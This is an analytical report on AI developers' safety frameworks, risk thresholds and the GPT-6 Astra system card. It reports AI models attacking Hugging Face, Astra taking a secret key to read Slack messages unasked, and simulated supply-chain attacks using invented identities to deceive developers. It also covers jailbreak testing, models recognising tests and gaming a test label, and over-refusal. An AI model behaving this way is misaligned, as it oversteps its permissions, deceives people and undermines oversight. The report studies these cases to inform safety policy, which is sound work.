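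Meta starts from the disasters it wants to prevent, such as an automated attack that compromises a large company's well-protected network, or widespread economic damage from fraud and scams. For each outcome, it describes how an attack might unfold and which model abilities would make it possible. Meta commits to stopping development if it cannot reduce the danger enough, but only for a model that would "uniquely enable" one of these scenarios. The commitment would therefore not apply if another company's model already made the same attack possible. Meta also aims to reduce risk to "moderate levels", but does not define "moderate".

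xAI comes closer to using numbers. Its framework defines the harm it wants to prevent through misuse as more than a hundred deaths, or over $1 billion in damage, from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorist attacks on critical infrastructure. It has no equivalent figure for loss of control. xAI also uses rates as criteria, with one limit on how often a model may answer restricted queries and another on how often it may be dishonest in a benchmark, which is a standard set of test questions.

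Rates like these are easy to check but hard to convert into a number of deaths. Suppose, for illustration, that a developer requires a model to answer no more than one restricted query in 100. If each rewording of a question has an independent one percent chance of success, a user who tries 100 versions has about a 63 percent chance of getting at least one answer. If the failures are instead concentrated in one subject, the user may succeed almost immediately on that subject and never on any other.

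To estimate deaths from how often a model answers restricted queries, the developer would also need to know how many users want to hurt people, how much the answers would help them, how many could carry out the remaining steps, and how many people a successful attack would kill. A model that complies with five percent of restricted queries could be safer than one that complies with one percent, if the first model's answers contain only what is in any textbook. The dishonesty rate is an even weaker guide to harm, because most lies in a benchmark would hurt nobody, and a model that rarely lies could still do so when a lie would do the most harm.

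xAI has also withdrawn numbers. A draft of its framework contained specific capability thresholds, which were missing from the final version of August 2025. In the month before, the company had released Grok 4, whose scores on hacking tests exceeded the thresholds in the draft. The timing looks bad, although it doesn't prove that xAI removed the figures for this reason. The company may also have decided that the tests were poor measures of danger.

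### How developers justify accepting a risk

The simplest justification for releasing a model is that it can't do anything catastrophic. OpenAI could still make this argument in April 2025, when it wrote that even its most advanced models, without safeguards, were not capable enough to pose severe risks in areas such as biology and hacking. Less than a year and a half later, it rated Astra Critical. The argument also depends on testers finding everything a model can do, but OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on a model's capabilities, because users keep finding ways to get more out of the same model.

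A developer can argue that a model with dangerous abilities adds little to the danger that already exists. This argument from marginal risk depends heavily on the baseline. For its High threshold in biology, OpenAI compares a model with the tools available in 2021, so it cannot discount a new model's risk on the grounds that last year's model was already dangerous. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used "other available tools", a baseline that rises whenever anyone releases a more capable tool.

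OpenAI uses its fixed baseline only to decide whether a model has reached the threshold. When its Safety Advisory Group then decides whether the safeguards are good enough, the group also considers the risk from models that other companies have already released. A rival's careless release can therefore make the remaining risk from OpenAI's own model look more acceptable.

Developers also point to benefits, and OpenAI mentions defence as well as attack when it explains why it tracks hacking. This matters because withholding a model could leave defenders worse off. But OpenAI does not list benefits among its grounds for judging whether safeguards are sufficient, whereas a regulator considers them when approving a medicine. Nor does OpenAI state in its published rules how much added danger from attackers a given gain in protection for defenders would justify, so it is hard to know whether benefits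 affect its decisions or only help to explain them.

### What happens when rivals don't follow the rules

The most controversial justification is that other companies will go ahead anyway. OpenAI and Anthropic both allowed for this in their rules. Under OpenAI's clause on marginal risk, if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, "we could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require". OpenAI must first rigorously confirm what the rival has done. It must also judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

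Anthropic's version 2.2 had a similar clause. If another company developed the same dangerous abilities without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards". Its reason was that "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small".

There is a reasonable case for these clauses. If a dangerous model is already available to everyone, keeping strict safeguards on a second one may protect few people, and customers may move to the less careful company. A company that loses customers also loses influence over how the industry behaves. OpenAI's requirement to announce the change is also valuable, since rivals and governments would at least learn of it.

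But the clauses make it easier for companies to lower their standards together. If three companies each let one percent of dangerous requests through and one let its rate rise to ten percent, the second could go to nine percent and still be more protective than the first. The third could follow if it used the same rule. OpenAI's condition about overall risk is meant to prevent this, but it becomes easier to meet as the rival gets worse, because each additional failure adds proportionally less to the total. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk against competitors could weaken standards across the industry.

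OpenAI's clause also depends on information it may not have. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report, describes a proposal for common safety standards by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman. In support, they said that OpenAI had paused work on its most capable models without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards, and that the pause had put it at a competitive disadvantage. A company in that position would struggle to rigorously confirm that a rival's safeguards are weaker than its own.

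Under the proposal, developers would have to show adequate safeguards each time a model was about to pass an agreed level of capability. Altman and Brockman want to base these levels partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. Pachocki concedes that laboratories can't easily compare their perplexity scores, and that the measure misses gains from reasoning step by step. For the first level, the proposed criteria would focus on monitorability, or how reliably a monitor can detect bad behaviour from a model's written reasoning and actions. Common rules would remove some of the competitive pressure behind the relaxation clauses, but they would still set thresholds by capability, and someone would have to define "adequate" safeguards.

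### How the frameworks score

Stelling and colleagues, most of whom work at the French organisation SaferAI, scored the twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria. The criteria came from a proposal that adapts risk management from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework got zero on a criterion the company did not mention, about 50 percent for a decent but incomplete treatment, and 100 percent for an exemplary one. Firm promises earned more than vague phrases such as "we may consider".

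Overall scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with OpenAI at 33 percent and a median of 18. Scores were lower for defining a risk tolerance, the most risk a company is willing to accept. Meta scored highest, at 22 percent, because it described most clearly the outcomes it wanted to prevent. OpenAI scored 16 percent and xAI 13, and almost all the others scored below 10. No company scored above 10 percent on the narrower criterion of combining severity with probability.

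These percentages depend on the criteria and evidence used. Another group, AI Lab Watch, used broader evidence and gave Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 5 percent, whereas Stelling and colleagues scored the two companies almost equally. They scored only written commitments, so a careless company with a detailed document could outscore a careful one with a short document. Siméon Campos, an author of their assessment, was also first author of the proposal behind its criteria, and SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, which came third. The assessment predates version 3 of Anthropic's framework and OpenAI's second framework.

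The finding about probability is more reliable than the ranking. It depends less on weights or fine judgments, because a reader can check whether a document states a maximum acceptable probability. The framework OpenAI wrote after the assessment also sets no such maximum in its rules for accepting risk.

### Is it too early for numbers?

Developers reply that the science is too young. Cohere leaves autonomous and self-replicating AI out of its framework because, it says, studies of how likely such dangers are remain "limited in their methodological maturity and transparency". OpenAI says it does not yet match the safety cases of aviation and nuclear power because each new level of capability brings complexity that developers have not seen before. Stelling and colleagues partly agree, saying that low scores may be natural in such a new field.

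The immaturity of the science is a strong reason not to put a number on risk, since a false number could reassure people more than admitting uncertainty would. But it does not settle how cautious a company should be. Cohere responds to weak evidence about a danger by leaving that danger out, while OpenAI has responded to weak evidence about a model by applying stronger safeguards. A company could cite immature science to justify either choice, so it must also have some other reason for the one it makes.

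A company can say how much risk it would accept before the science of AI risk is mature, just as a town council can set a limit on the risk of drowning at a pool without forecasting how many people will drown. Stelling and colleagues argue that a developer that states no tolerance still sets one implicitly through the safeguards it chooses, and that outsiders then have trouble noticing if it later accepts more risk.

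Stelling and colleagues also checked whether companies sought outside advice or public input when deciding how much risk to accept, a step that requires no new science. Almost every company scored zero. The highest score was Google DeepMind's 10 percent, for mentioning that research and discussions within the industry informed its capability levels.

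## What would an explicit risk threshold for AI look like?

A developer could state its risk threshold in one sentence. Koessler and colleagues suggest saying that the likelihood that cybercriminals use an AI system to cause a given amount of economic damage must not rise by more than a given number of percentage points. Most of the difficulty is in choosing the two numbers, but the developer also has to decide which harms the threshold covers.

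An explicit risk threshold must specify, among other things, the period over which harm is counted. Twelve months would suit a company's planning, but terrorists might take several years to build a biological weapon, so a yearly limit could miss attacks that began with this year's model. The threshold must also specify where harm is counted, which for a product sold worldwide is probably the whole world. It also needs a rule for deciding which harms to attribute to the model. A lawyer would ask whether the harm would have happened without the model, but that test alone would make the developer answerable for a huge number of remote effects. One option is to count only direct harms, which would include an attack planned with the model's help but not the hardship of a worker who lost a job to it.

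The limit should also be stricter when it covers fewer dangers. American regulators once allowed a risk of 30 in a million each from a rocket launch's explosive debris, toxic gas and blast. They later replaced these limits with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three dangers together, close to the previous total of 90. Applying the new figure to each danger separately would have roughly tripled the allowed risk.

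### Using one kind of threshold to set the other

Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds because they concern the harm itself. A developer that sets separate capability thresholds for hacking and biology may accept far more risk from one than from the other without noticing. If it measured both risks in expected deaths or dollars of damage, it could compare them and spend its safety budget where it would prevent the most harm. But the developer would need someone to estimate the risk, whereas testers can measure a model's abilities much more directly.

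Their proposal combines the two. The company first decides how much risk it will accept. It then builds a risk model, a map of the ways an AI model's abilities could lead to harm. For example, the AI model might give advice on growing a pathogen to a group that follows it and releases the pathogen in a city. The company works backwards from the harm and looks for the level of ability at which the risk would exceed its limit without added safeguards. That level becomes the capability threshold. The company also uses the map to help identify safeguards that would bring the risk back down. From then on, staff mostly test whether AI models have reached the threshold.

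Koessler and colleagues point out that a capability threshold can be too strict if the company sets it without considering how likely harm is. For example, the people who would misuse the capability may be unable to access the model.

The company can also directly compare its risk estimate with the limit before a big decision. For now, Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds to inform decisions without determining them, because the estimates are too unreliable. If the estimate exceeds the limit, the company might have to notify its board or a regulator, or run more tests, but the release would not be blocked automatically.

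### A worked example

Every input in this example is an assumption, chosen to keep the arithmetic simple:

- Society tolerates an added chance of 1 in 10,000 per year that somebody carries out a mass-casualty attack with a public model's help.
- Each year, 200 people make a determined attempt to get that help.
- Full help raises each person's chance of success by 2 percentage points.

Without safeguards, the model would add 200 × 0.02 = 4 successful attacks a year on average. To bring this down to 0.0001, the safeguards may fail for only a small fraction of the attackers:

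0.0001 / (200 × 0.02) = 0.000025

That threshold lets 1 in 40,000 determined attackers get through, or about one every 200 years if there are 200 attackers a year. The rate is per attacker, so if an attacker sends 1,000 prompts with independent chances of success, each prompt can have only about a 1 in 40 million chance of getting through.

The next table varies the number of attackers and the effect of full help tenfold in each direction. Each cell gives the share of determined attackers for whom the safeguards may fail:

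| Attackers per year (assumed) | Help adds 0.2 points | Help adds 2 points | Help adds 20 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 in 400 | 1 in 4,000 | 1 in 40,000 |
| 200 | 1 in 4,000 | 1 in 40,000 | 1 in 400,000 |
| 2,000 | 1 in 40,000 | 1 in 400,000 | 1 in 4,000,000 |

The most lenient and the strictest answers differ by a factor of 10,000, although each input varies by at most a factor of ten from its middle value. The answer depends just as much on the tolerated risk. Among the limits that Koessler and colleagues collected for accidents with 1,000 deaths, Britain's upper limit for transporting dangerous substances is 1 in 10,000 per year, the same as in the example. Switzerland's upper limit for tunnels and fixed installations is 1 in a billion. Under the Swiss limit, the safeguards could fail for only 1 attacker in 4 billion.

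The calculation also assumes that the safeguards fail for one attacker at a time. If somebody published a jailbreak that worked for everyone, all 200 attackers would get full help, and the chance of at least one extra attack that year would be about 98 percent. To keep the yearly chance of any extra attack at 1 in 10,000, the chance of such a jailbreak would have to be below about 1 in 9,800. That limit is less strict than 1 in 40,000, but a year with such a jailbreak would bring four extra attacks on average. The threshold therefore has to specify whether it limits the chance of at least one attack or the average number of attacks.

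The developer can get a capability threshold by doing the same calculation in reverse. If it believes that its safeguards fail for 1 determined attacker in 100 (again an assumption), full help may add at most 0.0001 / (200 × 0.01) = 0.00005 to each attacker's chance, or 0.005 percentage points. The model in the example adds 400 times that limit. The developer would struggle to measure such a small effect in a trial with volunteers, so it would have to infer the capability threshold from a risk model.

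### Where the inputs could come from

Quantitative risk models replace assumptions like these with estimates. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine of them, for scenarios ranging from amateur phishing to espionage by the most capable states. Each model multiplies four factors:

expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

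Because the four factors are multiplied together, the expected damage would be about five times as high if AI raised each one by half. Errors multiply too, so if all four estimates were three times too high, the result would be 81 times too high.

The team began with a baseline, a world in which AI gives attackers no meaningful help, and estimated its factors from crime statistics, case studies and expert review. To estimate the effect of AI, they used the benchmarks Cybench, which has 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, which has 40 real software flaws. They asked experts to estimate each factor if attackers had an AI system that could solve every task up to a certain difficulty. A companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), explains that the link between a model's abilities and real harm is too complex to calculate directly, so experts have to estimate it.

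Of the 43 cybersecurity experts the team approached, nine took part. They estimated each factor in one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies, by giving a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two. They then discussed their reasons and revised their answers. Each expert had to make 50 such sets of estimates for that scenario alone. Repeating this for all nine scenarios would have been too slow, so the team also had the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different security experts, and one human expert checked its answers for implausible values.

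A Monte Carlo simulation then combined the estimates. Each run picked one expert, drew a value for each factor from that expert's range, and multiplied the values. Repeating this many times gave a spread of possible damage instead of a single figure.

The best AI systems of October 2025 raised the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios and lowered it in the other two, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts thought AI tools would sometimes hinder skilled attackers, but part of the drop probably comes from the method, because they often gave narrower ranges than the baseline, which cut off the worst outcomes and lowered the average.

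The uncertainty was large even in the scenario the human experts covered. Their estimate of the increase in risk was sometimes more than ten times that of the simulated experts. Their average was also above the range containing the middle half of the simulated outcomes, because a few very bad possibilities raised it. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions at this stage.

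They also assume that attackers have full access to a model's dangerous abilities. Their results therefore apply to a model whose safeguards don't work, as does the figure of 4 attacks a year in the worked example. To get the residual risk, a developer would still have to estimate how often the safeguards fail.

Biological attacks are rare, so there is much less data on them than on cybercrime. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) sets out what a numerical trigger for biological weapons would require and concludes that nobody can specify one yet. Researchers have no accepted benchmark that covers every stage of an attack and that models haven't already mastered. They also lack expert estimates, like the 2 percentage points in the worked example, of how much a model helps at each stage.

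### Added risk and total risk

The worked example limits marginal risk, the risk that one model adds. A threshold could instead limit total risk, for instance by requiring that the yearly chance of a mass-casualty attack from any source stay below 1 in 1,000 (an invented figure). Total risk is closer to what the public cares about, but no single developer controls it. Koessler and colleagues usually prefer marginal risk where AI makes an existing danger worse. For a new danger, such as an AI system that escapes human control, there is no existing risk to subtract.

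They add that the increase should be stated as an absolute amount, not a percentage, because a 5 percent rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5 percent rise in deaths from shark attacks. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* gives a doubling of the attacker's chance of success as its example of a trigger, which is a ratio. Doubling adds only one in a million to a one-in-a-million chance but adds one in ten to a one-in-ten chance, so a regulator would also need to know the starting chance.

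A more serious objection to marginal limits is that many small increases can add up. If 20 models each use their full allowance of 1 in 10,000 per year, and their effects are separate, the total added risk is about 1 in 500 per year. Percentage limits are worse because the increases compound. If each of 20 releases raises the current risk by 10 percent, the final risk is almost seven times the original. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, warn that using existing models as the baseline could lead to this kind of exponential growth.

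A defender of marginal limits can answer that the effects often overlap, since an attacker who already has full help from one model gains little from a second with the same knowledge. This is true, but if two companies release equally dangerous models on the same day, each can correctly claim that withholding its own model would have changed nothing, and by that reasoning neither is responsible for the danger. Koessler and colleagues see a similar problem if a company's estimates include the models it expects from its rivals, because every company could then behave recklessly on the grounds that the others will.

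Some increases are also permanent. A developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. Raman and colleagues therefore argue that a developer must not justify an open-weight release by comparing it with its own previous one.

A fixed baseline, like the one OpenAI uses for biology, wouldn't stop 20 developers from each using a full allowance, so somebody would also have to set a total and divide it among them. If ten developers shared the 1 in 10,000 equally, each could add 1 in 100,000, and the safeguards in the worked example could fail for only 1 attacker in 400,000. Every new competitor would make the limit stricter for the rest, which developers would surely resent. But a crowded market gives the people exposed to the risk no reason to accept more of it.

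### Proposed limits for intolerable risk

Raman and colleagues, writing for a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley, also proposed limits for eight categories of risk, including cyberattacks, deception, discrimination and economic disruption. They call a risk intolerable if no benefit could justify it. They state most of their limits in words, but give numbers for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

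These numbers are meant for uplift studies. In these studies, one group of volunteers plans a fictitious attack using only the internet, another group also uses an AI model, and experts grade the plans. The risk is intolerable if the model raises the chance of success at any stage of an attack by at least 25 percentage points. It is also intolerable if the model brings a novice halfway to an expert's level and the rise is at least 10 points.

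Such a limit is much easier to check than a yearly probability, but it doesn't determine the risk. In a hypothetical attack with five stages, each of which an unaided attacker completes half the time, the chance of completing all five is about 3 percent. A model that raised the success rate at one stage to 75 percent would reach the limit, although the overall chance would be only 4.7 percent. If a model instead raised the rate to 74 percent at every stage, it would stay just below the limit, but the overall chance would be 22 percent. The limit also leaves out how many people try, so it works as a capability threshold rather than a risk threshold.

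Raman and colleagues want "good, not perfect" thresholds, with margins of safety to allow for the imperfections. They set the limit well below the point where a model turns a novice into an expert. They suggest that some thresholds should ignore safeguards, because attackers can bypass them with jailbreaks or remove them by further training. They also say developers could compare the upper end of the estimated range with the limit. If a study found a rise of 15 points with a plausible range of 3 to 27, the model would pass on the average but fail on the upper end, and the developer would need a larger study.

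Some of their numbers are tentative, including the limit for deception. Unless there is strong evidence that a model is aligned, they would treat it as an intolerable risk once it can distinguish a test from real use at least 60 percent of the time, since a model that recognises tests could behave well only during them. Guessing would give 50 percent. They present the figure as preliminary because a model could hide this ability by answering at random.

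By June 2025, the same researchers thought models were starting to approach the thresholds companies had set for themselves. In the opinion piece *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025) concluded that society would have to learn to refuse some releases.

### The case against numbers

Critics of numerical thresholds worry about false precision. The consultancy Gryphon Scientific estimated that a laboratory accident could cause a global pandemic once every 560 to 13,000 years. Even that wide range drew heavy criticism because it depended on so many assumptions. An estimate for AI would need even more, and a board shown a single figure such as "1 in 10,000" may forget the assumptions behind it.

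Murray and colleagues reply that published numbers let experts see exactly where they disagree. For example, one expert may expect 20 attackers a year and another 2,000.

Unknown threats are harder to account for, because a risk model contains only the scenarios that somebody thought of. Raman and colleagues caution that relying on such models alone could focus attention on the dangers that are easiest to quantify. A developer can set a stricter limit to allow for threats it has missed, but it has to guess how much stricter. This is a good reason to keep other grounds for refusing a release, including some that don't involve probability.

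Estimates are also easy to manipulate. If a developer's safeguards fail for 1 determined attacker in 400, it can meet the limit in the worked example by assuming 20 attackers a year and a benefit of 0.2 points, neither of which looks absurd. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the estimates, or that companies ask separate assessors about separate stages, such as acquiring a pathogen and releasing it, so that no single assessor controls the result. They also note that governments have intelligence on how many people want to carry out attacks, while companies know how people use their models. It would make sense for a government to supply the number of attackers, since a developer knows less about it and has a reason to pick a low one.

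Koessler and colleagues think a threshold is easiest to defend for single events that cause large-scale harm, where the developer supplies the user directly. Some critics object that AI, like electricity, has so many uses that nobody could hold the supplier responsible for all of them. Koessler and colleagues agree, but reply that courts face the same problem and solve it by limiting which effects count.

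People also disagree about how to value a life and how cautious to be when the evidence is poor. But developers already answer these questions implicitly whenever they release a model.

Even a very uncertain estimate can be enough to decide some cases. Suppose experts agreed only that the true inputs lay somewhere in the table above. A model whose safeguards failed for 1 determined attacker in 20 would exceed the limit in all nine cells, so nobody would need to know which cell was right. If the safeguards failed for 1 in 10,000, the model would pass in three cells and fail in six, and the decision-maker would have to choose how much weight to give the worse cells.

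## Why do safety reports not show whether a bar is met?

Anyone outside a company who wants to compare a model's risk with a limit has to start from its system card, the report on tests and safeguards that the developer publishes with the model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers the first model that OpenAI rated Critical in hacking and gives the results of dozens of tests. Astra did better than its predecessor on most of them, but readers can't work out from that whether Astra is safe enough.

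### What OpenAI measured

OpenAI mostly compared Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model that was already public. For one comparison, it used a fixed set of jailbreak prompts, which it had instructed AI models to write to get past its older models' safeguards. Astra refused 91.5 percent of the prompts about hacking, and Sol refused 59 percent. Half the prompts came from an attacker model that OpenAI had not used to produce training data, so Astra probably hadn't just learned to recognise the attacks. But the comparison favours Astra, because OpenAI chose prompts designed to defeat earlier models.

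OpenAI based another test on the July incident in which its models broke into Hugging Face. It took the hardest tasks from ExploitGym, the hacking benchmark the models were working on at the time, and planted a second copy of the answer in the surrounding test equipment. To reach this copy, a model had to attack systems outside its task. According to OpenAI, Sol tried this in 56 percent of the tests and Astra never did.

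OpenAI also replayed 54,218 coding tasks that its employees had given to AI models. Astra and Sol each continued every task from the same point, while another AI model simulated the tools they used. An automated monitor then looked for misaligned behaviour. It flagged Astra 34 times and Sol 73 times for actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. In one of these cases, a user asked Astra to find out why a service was sending duplicate notifications. Astra extracted a secret key from the running service and used it to read Slack messages, without asking permission.

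On 1 September 2026, two days before it published the card, OpenAI concluded that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm for release". It was then still running a new round of red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses.

### What is missing between the scores and the conclusion

OpenAI does not say in the card what refusal rate would have blocked the release, so readers can't tell whether it considered 91.5 percent comfortable or barely adequate. They can't infer the threshold from Sol's 59 percent either, because OpenAI had rated Sol at a lower level of danger.

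OpenAI does publish pass marks for its tests of whether a model is capable enough in biology to need stronger safeguards. On a set of virology questions, for instance, the mark is 31 percent, roughly what an expert at the 80th percentile scores, and Astra scored about 56 percent. Astra exceeded the marks on three of four such tests, so OpenAI treated it as High in biology. For three new tests of the Critical level, OpenAI surveyed 14 outside experts, chose a mark for each test and called the marks preliminary. OpenAI can therefore set a number even when it finds the number hard to choose, but it hasn't published one for how well the safeguards must work.

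OpenAI may have such numbers internally. The Preparedness Framework requires staff to specify how effective each safeguard should be, and the card contains only a summary of an internal Safeguards Report. Samadi (2026) compares developers' safety documents in *From Risk Framework to Public Claim* and warns that when a company compresses its internal file into a system card, "the reader may see the outcome without seeing the full evidentiary route". Attackers would learn very little from a minimum refusal rate, although OpenAI has good reason to withhold details that would help them. OpenAI also promises not to accept further decline in Astra's monitorability "beyond a limit", but doesn't give the limit.

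As with xAI's limit on restricted queries, nobody can calculate risk from a refusal rate without knowing how many people will attack the system, and the card doesn't estimate that number. The card also omits the failure rate of the whole product. OpenAI measured the 91.5 percent without the classifiers, which are automated filters that check conversations for dangerous content, so the public product should do much better.

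OpenAI tested the whole product against jailbreaks. Four private red-teaming companies found none that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. OpenAI's own automated searches, which had access to Astra's private reasoning and the internal safeguard policies, found new jailbreaks that got the product to help write attacks. OpenAI then added protections against them. These results are encouraging, but they don't show how many jailbreaks remain or how long a skilled attacker would need to find one.

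The harm from each failure has probably grown as well. The security company Irregular gave both models 226 challenges in finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware. Astra solved 86 and Sol solved 34, so someone who gets past Astra's safeguards has a more capable hacking tool. On the jailbreak prompts, Astra failed 8.5 percent of the time and Sol 41 percent, almost five times as often. If a successful attacker could do five times as much damage with Astra, that would roughly cancel out the improvement. Nobody knows how much more damage an attacker could do with Astra, and the number of solved challenges doesn't translate directly into damage. Without some estimate of that difference, we can't conclude from better safeguards on a stronger model that the risk has fallen.

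Several outside organisations tested Astra before its release, and OpenAI deserves credit for publishing unfavourable results. But the testing was limited. Apollo Research, which looks for deception by AI models, had three days. Astra often wrote in its reasoning that it might be in a test, so Apollo thought the low rates of misbehaviour it found were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment. More importantly, these organisations tested particular abilities and behaviours, and the card contains no outside judgement on whether the remaining risk was acceptable. OpenAI's leadership made that judgement on the advice of the company's own Safety Advisory Group.

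### An outside test with a different result

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, was one of those organisations. It designed its test after models had carried out supply-chain attacks on real open-source projects. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker corrupts software that other people will install or build into their own.

AISI gave Astra difficult hacking exercises where earlier attempts had failed and somebody seemed to have left internet access on by accident. Other AI models simulated everything Astra could reach. In 60 of 499 runs (12 percent), Astra went beyond the exercise and took malicious action against simulated outside targets. Across the tests, it wrote malicious code for an open-source project, invented identities to deceive the developers, and made some honest contributions first to win their trust.

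OpenAI, by contrast, found that Astra never attacked the planted targets, but it had planted only two kinds, both inside the test equipment, whereas AISI simulated what looked like the whole internet. The instructions mattered even more. In those 499 runs, AISI did not tell Astra whether it was allowed to use the internet. When AISI ruled it out more explicitly, Astra misbehaved in only 2 of 500 runs. One change of wording made the rate 30 times lower, so a figure for how often Astra oversteps means little without the instructions it received. Most people write instructions less carefully than a government laboratory does, but few of them ask for a hacking exercise.

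The 12 percent may not reflect how Astra would behave in real use, because Astra often considered that its surroundings might be simulated and sometimes correctly pointed out mistakes in the simulation. If it attacked only when it had worked out that its surroundings were simulated, the result would be much weaker evidence. But AISI noted that in earlier incidents, other companies' models had wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated before acting outside their task. AISI was still running experiments on this when OpenAI published the card.

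Testers also choose which safeguards to leave on. According to OpenAI, AISI turned off the classifiers for hacking in an earlier exercise with GPT-5.6 Sol to measure what the underlying model could do. OpenAI also ran its own jailbreak and planted-target tests without the full set of safeguards. Such tests help show what happens if the outer safeguards fail, but they don't measure the residual risk of the product people use. An acceptance criterion would have to specify which safeguards are on during the test.

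OpenAI reported AISI's result deep in the card. On the same day, it published a shorter list of the most important points. That list, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), includes the halving of serious flags and the drop in monitorability but not the simulated supply-chain attacks. Someone who read only the list would have come away with a more favourable picture.

External and internal test results also differed in biology. Astra responded safely to 99.8 percent of the severe biological requests in OpenAI's own test. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested a version with safeguards and found that it refused 82.9 percent of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse. Both figures can be right, because the two organisations used different questions and set different limits on what the model should answer. Without an agreed test and pass mark, however, supporters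 and critics of the release can each cite the figure that suits them.

### Suicide and psychosis in everyday use

Data on catastrophic attacks will always be scarce, but millions of people talk to chatbots about their troubles. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates how many users show signs of a mental health crisis and how well an updated version of GPT-5 responded to them. The first estimate gives the number of people exposed to a possible failure, which is one of the figures missing from the Astra card.

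OpenAI gave this as a share of weekly users. Based on the roughly 800 million weekly users ChatGPT had at the time, Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed* calculated that about 560,000 people a week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. The same calculation gives 1.2 million for suicidal planning or intent. The last two columns of the table give the share of responses that complied with OpenAI's guidelines in its own tests, each of which used more than 1,000 difficult conversations.

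| Signs in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | People per week | Compliance before the update | Compliance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 27% | 92% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 77% | 91% |
| Strong emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 50% | 97% |

OpenAI deliberately filled its tests with conversations that its models were likely to handle badly. Multiplying the 9 percent of test responses about suicide that still fell short by 1.2 million people would therefore not give a sound estimate of bad responses a week. For real conversations about suicide and self-harm, OpenAI reported only that responses falling short of its guidelines had become about 65 percent less common.

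OpenAI didn't say how often the old model fell short. If the old model fell short 10 percent of the time, the new one falls short 3.5 percent of the time, which would affect 42,000 people a week if each of the 1.2 million received one relevant response. If the old model fell short only 1 percent of the time, the figure would be 4,200. Both figures are consistent with what OpenAI published.

The estimates of how many people are affected are uncertain too. OpenAI warned that such conversations are so rare that small differences in measurement can change the numbers a lot. For example, a detector that wrongly flagged one in 1,000 of 800 million users would produce 800,000 false alarms, two thirds of the total reported for suicidal planning. Even experts disagree about what a good response is. Clinicians who rated responses for OpenAI agreed only 71 to 77 percent of the time, so a target would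 also have to specify who judges the responses.

OpenAI set no such target. It said it would add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard tests for future models, but it didn't say what score a model would need before release. The argument that the science is too young to support numerical limits is weaker here than for biological weapons. OpenAI sees these conversations every week, and it could publish at least a rough estimate of how often its model falls short, along with the highest rate it would accept.

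### In defence of scores without pass marks

OpenAI has a sensible reason for reporting improvement on hard tests. If every model scores 99 percent, the test no longer helps the developer find weaknesses or see which model is better, so OpenAI designs its tests so that current models don't get close to a perfect score. It also changes its questions, graders and policies over time, and warns readers not to compare scores from different system cards. A pass mark of 95 percent would mean something different after each change, but two models can still be compared fairly on the same test. When one model attacks a planted target in more than half of its attempts and the next never does, something about the model has almost certainly changed.

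Fixed targets also encourage developers to game them. The easiest way to raise a refusal rate is to refuse more of everything, and Astra may have done a little of this. SecureBio found that Astra refused more harmful biology requests than Sol but allowed only 95.3 percent of harmless ones, down from 99 percent. Before the release, OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards against hacking might interrupt legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*.

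Models can find shortcuts of their own. In one biology test, the model had to identify which of five proteins would bind to a target, without being told how many would. Some unfinished versions of OpenAI's models inferred that only one would, because a label in the test's software included the phrase "single_true". OpenAI had used a score of 30 percent on this test as a sign that a model might be reaching the Critical level, but has since retired the test.

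Finally, people can use evidence that no score captures. In AISI's simulation, Astra often asked for permission before doing something questionable, and sometimes went ahead after receiving only a reply it had recognised as automated. A careful reader can learn this from the transcripts, but not from the count of 60 in 499.

These are good reasons not to release a model just because it has reached a certain score, but much weaker reasons to have no minimum score. A driving examiner judges the whole drive but still fails a candidate who runs a red light. A developer could make the test harder to game by letting an outside group keep the questions secret, and by limiting both wrongly refused and wrongly answered requests. If the test changed, the developer could publish a new minimum and explain it. OpenAI already treats its cutoff scores for biological ability as revisable aids to judgment,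 and there is no obvious reason it could not do the same for safeguards.

### How outside experts grade the testing

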